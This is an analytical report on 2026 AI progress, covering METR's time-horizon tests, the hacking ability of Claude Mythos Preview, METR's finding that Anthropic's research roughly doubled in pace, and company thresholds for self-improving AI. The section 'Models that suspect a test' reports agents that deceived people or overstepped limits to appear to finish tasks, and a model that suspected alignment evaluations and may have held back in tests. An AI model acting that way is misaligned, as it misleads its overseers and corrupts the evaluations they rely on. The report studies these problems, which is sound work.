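Forecasters still disagree about the date. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback for a later date. Trained auditors, access agreements and automated tests would be useful whether the date is 2027 or later. An emergency pause is harder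 to time from a forecast, because a company that stops for three months in 2027 may use up its lead before the dangerous model exists.

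## Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of capability tests

The AI Futures Project bases its dates partly on METR's time horizons. In spring 2026, Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that METR could no longer measure properly because too few of METR's tasks were hard enough. The model was also much better than earlier ones at attacking software, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous for a public release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code.

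### Nine weeks from restricted to general release

METR ran a limited evaluation of an early version of Mythos Preview in March. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before general release |
|---|---|---|
| March | METR tests an early version | 70–100 |
| 7 April | Glasswing organisations get a later version | 63 |
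| 8 May | METR publishes a time horizon for the early version | 32 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | 0 |
| 11 June | Epoch AI publishes its review of the model's hacking skills | 2 days after |

METR tested the model between one and five weeks before the Glasswing organisations got it. The result did not become public until 8 May, at least 38 days after the test. That left anyone relying on it 32 days to act before the general release. Epoch AI's review came out two days after the release.

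The Glasswing organisations had access to the model for nine weeks. Other software makers couldn't use it to search their code, though they could install fixes that the participants published. If METR had begun a study like its later 11-week one at Anthropic on 7 April, it wouldn't have finished before 9 June.

### How a time-horizon test works

METR (2026) had released a new version of its test, Time Horizon 1.1, only that January. It contains about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. A task's length is the average time taken by the contractors who completed it, or a researcher's estimate if none did.

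METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve that it fits to a model's successes and failures. In terms of odds, it is:

odds of success = (time horizon / task length)^β

When a task is as long as the model's time horizon, the model has a 50% chance of success (odds of 1 to 1). The slope, β, determines how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. A slope of about 0.6 roughly matches METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of 12 hours. With that slope, the model has a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task, and at least an 80% chance only on tasks of about 70 minutes or less.

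These percentages are averages over many tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of just over two hours. On tasks of about that length, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who gave it a two-hour task would often find that it failed however many times it tried.

The formula can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length. But the task length at which the model had an 80% chance of success almost doubled, to over two hours.

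### Why the error bars widened

METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The low end is below the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The high end is 2.2 doublings above Opus 4.6's horizon, or almost nine months of progress if time horizons double every four months. METR's measurement was therefore consistent with either no improvement over Opus 4.6 or a very large one.

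The interval was so wide because METR had few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted only 19 that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least once. Suppose that all 19 took exactly 12 hours, and that Mythos Preview had the same slope as Opus 4.6. The formula gives the average number of tasks it would pass:

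| Time horizon | Chance on a 12-hour task | Passes out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 45% | 8.5 |
| 16 hours | 54% | 10.3 |
| 55 hours | 71% | 13.6 |

Only about five passes separate the two ends of METR's interval, so a few tasks that happened to suit the model, or not, could move the estimate most of the way across it.

A model's time horizon is easiest to measure when METR has plenty of tasks that the model usually passes and plenty that it usually fails. Once the model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend its fitted curve beyond the data, and the result depends heavily on the shape METR assumes for the curve. When METR tried other reasonable curves on recent models, the estimated time horizons fell by up to 35%. In May, METR added a warning to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

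The choice of tasks mattered even more. METR keeps most of its tasks secret so that companies can't train models on them. When it left out the public ones, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over seven. Almost all the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks the model had done very well on. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

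Nobody knows exactly how long the tasks take, either. METR found that a researcher's estimate of a task's length has an 80% chance of being within a factor of four of the true figure. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which makes the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower their time horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the other direction. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates how long tasks take, and accounting for them raised time horizons by 28–47%.

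Doubling times are more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If METR overestimated the length of every task by 50%, every model's time horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better contractors, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

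Doublings also aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, so this unevenness matters more for comparisons with early models than for comparisons between recent ones.

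A regulator deciding in May could have planned for 55 hours as a safety margin or looked for evidence from harder tasks, though there wasn't much. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, mentions the MirrorCode test, which requires an AI to recreate a complex program without seeing its code. AI agents could complete some versions that would take people weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

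### How large was the jump?

Anthropic scored Mythos Preview on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Before Opus 4.6, its models gained about 15.7 points a year. For the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated a rate of 67.4 points a year, which is 4.3 times as fast.

The 4.3-fold increase depends on where the faster period starts. If it starts one model earlier, with Opus 4.5, progress was only 1.9 times as fast as before, but the faster period lasted about four and a half months. That again comes to a little over eight months of progress at the old rate. The estimates agree fairly well on how much Anthropic's models improved and differ mainly on how long the improvement took. Mythos Preview was between four and seven months ahead of the old trend on the day Anthropic announced it.

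Epoch AI looked only at hacking, and distinguished finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means working out an input that makes the program crash or run the attacker's commands. An attacker needs both skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

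Epoch AI found that people who argued Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5 were partly right, because some published scores came from the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The April version was much stronger, but several benchmarks were too easy to show it. The difference became clear only after researchers released harder benchmarks and AISI tested the April version. In one of AISI's simulated networks, the April version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

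That is a problem for any test that outsiders run before a release. METR's time horizon estimate also came from an early version, so even a perfect measurement might have underestimated the model that the Glasswing organisations received a few weeks later.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite human security researchers. But the organisations were also searching much harder than before, with up to $100 million of free use from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview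 found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This helps when people have to check every report. A security team that can check 20 reports a week confirms ten real flaws if half the reports are false alarms, but 18 if only a tenth are.

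The exploitation trend gives a rough estimate of how long defenders had to fix software before other models caught up with Mythos Preview. If progress had stayed on trend after April, that would have happened around early November 2026, with Epoch AI's interval running from July 2026 to May 2027. Anthropic released Fable 5 about five months before the November date. Whether defenders still had those five months to fix software depended on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked.

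### One larger training run

Anthropic may just have trained a bigger model, in which case its models' scores would jump once and then rise at about the old pace. If AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, the scores would keep rising faster than before.

Leaked information suggested that Mythos was a new tier of model, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7's score was back on the old trend. A general improvement in Anthropic's methods should have helped Opus 4.7 too, unless the improvement came too late to be used in that model. Anthropic also said that the gains it could identify came from human research, and that it had interviewed the people responsible to check that AI hadn't given them significant help.

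The size of the training run is less clear evidence. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had used about 10^27 operations, which is roughly what the industry's long-term trend would predict. But Anthropic might previously have been below that trend and caught up with a single large run.

Later models provide a better test. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew a chart of Anthropic's scores from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The scores fitted a jump followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before quite well, but not a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. The chart has few models on it, though. On this reading, the larger model explains much of the jump in April, and something else made progress faster afterwards.

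Which explanation was right made little difference to a company deciding how quickly to fix its software in April. If a model arrives seven months ahead of trend, defenders lose seven months of preparation, even if progress then returns to its old pace. The explanation matters more for longer-term plans. After a single jump, METR could have extended its test once and then kept to its usual schedule, but if progress stays faster, it has to replace its tasks more often.

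### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November, 28 weeks after warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would have become about three and a half times as long during those 28 weeks.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the January version of the test, compared with seven months in the period before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would already use a large share of AI companies' computing power and be harder to scale up. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. It also shows no sudden acceleration, but a trend fitted to many models can hide a recent change.

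The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old test, and more open-ended tasks in which success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas the best models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The rating and this finding can both be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being good enough to use.

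Much of the gap probably exists because reinforcement learning is hard to use where feedback is slow. To find out whether an evaluation is useful, researchers have to build it, run it on several models and see whether they learn anything. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on work its employees gave them than on the tasks in METR's original test. Naam compared these data with the benchmark trend, which implied that in early September the best models should succeed 80% of the time on tasks almost 27 hours long. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the length for OpenAI's own work, which would be about 12 minutes. For Google, it would be about nine minutes.

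Those figures are for 80% reliability, so they aren't comparable with METR's headline numbers. For Opus 4.6, the 80% figure was about a tenth of the 50% one. Even so, a gap of more than 100-fold is much too large to come from the choice of curve. METR had warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and a definite way to succeed.

Cotra had doubts about time horizons for another reason. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to over 100 hours, but she also wondered whether the measure would still mean much at that length. A software project of several months is mostly a collection of shorter jobs that several people can share, unlike fixing a single bug. If AI agents can reliably do two-week tasks, other agents might be able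 to plan a longer project and assign the pieces to them. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months.

### Where AI's research judgement beats experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a kind of judgement that matters more directly for self-improvement. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran the experiments. For comparison, they recruited 24 experts and took the best human attempt on each task. Those best attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Opus 5.5 to get equally far.

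This seems to contradict METR's finding that AI is poor at designing evaluations. The results probably differ because the model gets feedback sooner in TasteVal, where it sees the result of one experiment before choosing the next and can quickly correct a bad idea. When it designs an evaluation for METR, it gets no such feedback before it submits the work. "Research judgement" covers both skills, and a company could automate one long before the other.

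How well AI chooses experiments affects whether a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion. If the TasteVal result carried over to a company's real research, replacing its experts' choices with the model's would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. Eight tasks can't show whether it does, especially for experiments that work only at very large scale.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, AI would go from matching the best expert attempts to being 2.3 times as efficient in about 16 weeks, the time METR took to review Anthropic's risk report. An auditor could begin a review while people still chose experiments as well as AI did and finish it after people had fallen far behind.

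### Models that suspect a test

Models don't always attempt a test honestly. METR's *Progress Report* found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish, the work. An evaluator who misses this will overestimate what the model can do.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would act when it didn't suspect a test. In capability tests, this problem mainly makes failures hard to interpret. A model that breaks into a simulated network without cheating has the skill, whatever it suspected, but a model that fails may lack the skill or may have held back. A company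 that treats the failure as proof of safety could release a model that is more dangerous than it appeared in testing.

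## METR's measurement of acceleration at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research, which tests of a finished model can't show. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the argument.

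### Access and independence

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment, and they were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, and its forecasts for a future model.

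METR called this access unprecedented, but Lorica notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied heavily on figures that Anthropic supplied. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

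### One score from many benchmarks

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models score close to zero and strong ones close to 100%. The index puts benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. Epoch AI gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, k, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores:

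expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If k is 0.1, models 10, 20 and 30 points better should score 73%, 88% and 95%. The first ten points add 23 percentage points to the score and the last ten add only seven, so progress is hard to see once models have nearly mastered a benchmark. METR warns that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks.

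As with IQ, the size of a point depends on how the index is calculated. A rise from 150 to 155 may take less research than a rise from 130 to 135. If points get easier to gain higher up the scale, the index will show an acceleration even when research hasn't sped up.

Anthropic applies the same approach to its own models, including some it hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the unreleased models the most persuasive part of the public evidence. Mowshowitz thinks they rule out an explanation that the released models alone leave open, which is that capability jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

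### The estimate of 1.9

METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores have grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew from March 2024 to October 2025. The last column below gives each speed-up in months of progress at the earlier pace.

| Analysis | Speed-up | Progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 months |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5–2.8 | 18–34 months |
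| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 months |

The 95% interval accounts for noise in the data, but not for uncertainty about how best to analyse them. Other choices of method can lower the estimate to 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration. METR has two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

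METR's overall estimate was a twofold speed-up, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff didn't all agree. Mowshowitz says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

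AI progress has sped up this much before. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. AI could do very little AI research then, so a near-doubling in pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI also found no acceleration in one of the four measures it examined, which was based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. One possible reason is that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks.

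METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so nearly all of it came after that earlier acceleration. Reasoning models therefore can't explain the new speed-up unless companies have recently found a much better way to train them.

### Separating AI from compute and staff

A company's progress can speed up because it uses more training compute, hires more researchers, runs more experiments, finds a better training method or gets more help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

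Hiring is unlikely to explain the acceleration, because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, making software progress 2.5 times as fast through hiring alone would take about 21 times as many researchers.

Compute for experiments is harder to rule out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

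software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI triples research labour and the company also triples experiment compute, software progress triples. Based on the exponents, 55% of that gain is due to AI and 45% to compute. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes. On a logarithmic scale, AI's 44% of a doubling is a speed-up of 2^0.44, or about 1.36, rather than the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project uses.

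Comments from Anthropic staff support this explanation. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher who said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were. The weak point is Tadepalli's assumption that each extra chip costs the same as the last. Chips used for experiments can't also train models or serve customers, so the real cost of each extra chip probably rises. But by his calculation, AI would deserve credit for the full 80% only if that cost rose about 2.5-fold each time experiment compute doubled.

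Even if Tadepalli is right, AI may still be the underlying cause, because Anthropic would have had less reason to add the chips if its researchers hadn't become more productive. The distinction matters most for forecasts, because Anthropic can run better models as soon as it has them but can't keep tripling experiment compute without buying chips or taking them from other work.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, expects one, arguing that faster coding only shifts the bottleneck to hardware and to checking results. The two positions may be compatible for now, since a company that can still afford more chips won't be short of them. Outsiders can't test METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

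METR also says that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", meaning early indications that such contributions might come soon.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether METR's findings depended on the removed information. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a competitor could learn a lot from knowing which methods had worked.

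| Question | What readers can see | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Has progress accelerated? | Index scores and METR's range of estimates | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Is AI the cause? | The 80% guess, and the finding that training compute wasn't the cause | Most of the reasons for the guess |
| Will it continue? | The conclusion that no obvious bottleneck will stop it within a year | Details of the bottlenecks and forecasts |

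Readers can therefore dispute METR's estimate of how fast the scores have risen, and several have redrawn its chart. But they can't do the same with its account of what caused the rise, which matters more for predicting what happens next. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even the full evidence wouldn't have settled everything. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

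Access to Anthropic's private risk report led METR to conclude that the public version understated how much AI was speeding up research. The public version, from August, said that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one indicator.

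### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

The first step in Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour uplift is to work out how much faster software must be improving. The growth rates of software efficiency and training compute add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra growth:

software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / software's share of earlier growth

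Doubling the overall pace requires software progress to become 3 times as fast if software supplied half of the earlier growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra estimates a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the speed-up was and how much of it came from AI.

Because she gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, she then squares the software speed-up to get a labour uplift of four to nine.

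Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference. The table starts from software speed-ups of 2.5 to 3 and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Overall pace doubled, labour and experiments matter equally | 6–9 |
| AI caused only a 1.7-fold overall speed-up | 4–6 |
| Overall speed-up was 1.3, METR's low figure | 2–3 |
| Overall speed-up was 3, METR's high figure | 16–25 |
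| Labour matters slightly more (exponent of 0.55) | 5–7 |
| Extra labour is a poor substitute for experiments (ρ of −0.4) | 11–22 |
| Extra labour comes as more workers, who duplicate effort | 21–39 |
| Experiment compute grows as much as labour | 2.5–3 |

The last row shows Tadepalli's case. If Anthropic also tripled its experiment compute, the doubling would require at most a threefold uplift, and there would be no reason to believe in a tenfold one. Data on how Anthropic allocates its compute would be very helpful. The check that Anthropic dropped might not have provided this data, because it concerned the split between capabilities and safety.

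The row about extra workers shows why Cotra describes the uplift as researchers thinking, typing and reading ten times faster. A team of ten can't do in a day what one person does in ten days, since some steps have to wait for others. So we should expect staff to give a higher number when asked how many extra colleagues their AI tools are worth than when asked how much faster they work.

Cotra's last step, from 4–9 to about ten, allows for easy ideas running out sooner. Davidson and Houlden estimate that each doubling of software slows later progress by about 16%. Offsetting that slowdown takes about 41% more labour if labour has an exponent of 0.5. Going from an uplift of six to ten therefore covers about one and a half extra doublings. A company that had made two years' progress in one might well have used up more ideas than that, so ten could be too low. But Davidson suspects that AI progress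 has recently become easier, which would reduce the labour needed.

Other estimates vary just as widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a doubling requires an uplift of around 5x and says that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8x. Anthropic had said a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40x. Redwood Research is very sceptical of that figure if uplift means researchers working faster. But 40x is close to the top of the table's range for extra workers who duplicate effort, so Anthropic may have meant that kind of uplift.

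### Anthropic's figures about its own staff

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold uplift, but this only weakly supports Cotra's figure of ten, because her assumptions allow almost any answer from two to 40 and staff surveys tend to produce high numbers.

METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May. It thought the results gave little evidence about the level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Its own research had found that people struggle to estimate how much AI helps them. In a larger survey the same month, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. For example, a researcher who uses AI to make 20 charts in an hour instead of a week works much faster, but gains little value if only one chart was worth making.

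In June, Anthropic reported in "When AI builds itself" that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that eight times as much code would still imply a researcher uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed.

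The essay's other evidence also suggests gains with clear limits. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May, though another copy of Claude judged the results. Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

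Anthropic has since emphasised the share of research that AI does with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August. Campbell (2026) reported this figure in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure came from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposed measuring how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate compute.

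The 26% figure implies only a modest uplift. If it means 26% of the time the work would have taken people, staff freed from that part could produce about 1.35 times as much. For a tenfold uplift, AI would also have to make the remaining 74% of the work more than seven times as fast. The growth from 1% is more striking, but two data points aren't enough to predict the trend. A straight line through them reaches 100% in November 2027. If instead the odds of AI leading a piece of work keep doubling every month, as they did on average over those five months, the share reaches 90% around January 2027.

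A randomised experiment avoids the problems of surveys. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, randomly assigning each person to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from four months of model progress. The pilot compared only these two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The task also had a clear numerical goal, and AI is strongest on tasks of that kind.

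### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most dramatic outside evidence is METR's calculation that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Anyone can repeat the calculation because OpenAI published the numbers.

A sevenfold speed-up in pretraining is compatible with a much smaller speed-up in training overall. OpenAI made a lot of progress in those four years that didn't show up in the pretraining loss, including the step from GPT-4o to o3. Periods when the loss stopped improving make the earlier pace look slow and the recent one look fast. If those pauses halved the average pace for the earlier period, OpenAI's pretraining is now improving 3.5 times as fast as it did when the company was making steady progress on it.

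The cause is also uncertain. If gw is right that OpenAI was largely catching up, the loss should soon fall more slowly, whereas the fast pace could continue if AI is finding the improvements. OpenAI's record makes it less likely that the acceleration is specific to Anthropic's benchmarks, but it is little help in estimating AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up.

### Clear tasks and a share offering

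METR's main reservation is that the doubling may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. AI companies train their models on such tasks, so scores could rise quickly while performance on messier work improves at the old pace. Naam found a large gap between benchmark results and real work inside OpenAI and Google, but METR's estimate is too high only if that gap is growing. If models are much worse at messy work but improve at it equally fast, the speed-up is the same for both. Nobody has enough data on messy tasks to tell whether the gap is growing.

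This reservation matters less for self-improvement than for AI's effects on the wider economy, because much AI research consists of well-specified tasks. But in METR's 2026 tests, models were still poor at designing useful evaluations, so people have to do the research that needs that kind of judgement.

Sceptics also point to Anthropic's financial interest. Fortune (2026) noted that "When AI builds itself" appeared while Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in "When AI builds itself". METR's assessment came out two weeks before the shares began trading, and investors may well pay more for a company whose product helps to improve itself.

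That is a good reason to discount Anthropic's surveys and its choice of which figures to publish, but it is a weaker objection to METR's estimate. METR had no shares to sell, and it found that Anthropic's public report had made the acceleration look smaller than the private one did. A company trying to impress investors would have had an incentive to make it look larger. The more serious problem is that Anthropic produced most of the data and decided what readers could see. Even an honest evaluator can reach the wrong answer from partial figures, and outsiders can't look for the mistake.

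### Twelve weeks for one assessment

METR published its findings 85 days, or about 12 weeks, after starting work. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it previously would have in about 23 weeks (95% interval 18 to 34 weeks). METR's companion review concerned models from 15 July, and Anthropic had since made progress that would have taken about 31 weeks at its old pace.

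Most of the 12 weeks went on understanding what was causing the acceleration. Publication came only a week after the team finished at Anthropic. Detection wasn't slow either, since Anthropic could update its index whenever it tested a new model, and Mowshowitz notes that the company had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 in September.

If the speed-up reached four, an assessment of the same length would cover 48 weeks of progress at the old pace. METR would have to finish in under six weeks to fall no further behind than it did this time. A larger team could probably do some of the work faster. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about half a year of one person's time, and 15 interviews could fit into two weeks. Extra staff would help less with evidence that both METR and Anthropic found ambiguous. Results from the next few models might resolve some of that ambiguity,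 but each new leading model takes about three months to train.

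## Company thresholds for self-improving AI

METR's estimate of a doubled pace also matters for Anthropic's safety rules, because Anthropic had made a doubling one of the triggers for stronger precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have voluntary policies with similar thresholds. The exact definitions differ, and each company decides for itself whether it has reached its threshold.

### Anthropic's test of a doubled pace

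Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities.
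- It is plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

Doubling means making as much progress in one year as Anthropic would make in two at its baseline pace. The new pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it ever sustained without that help over at least three model generations. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies effective compute by nine, so a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81.

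Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, doubling research labour speeds up software progress by only about 23%.

Anthropic rewrote the definition in April, after readers said the wording was unclear, and revised it again in July to settle a difficult case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without them, but Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because progress didn't accelerate. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

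### What Anthropic has to do after a doubling

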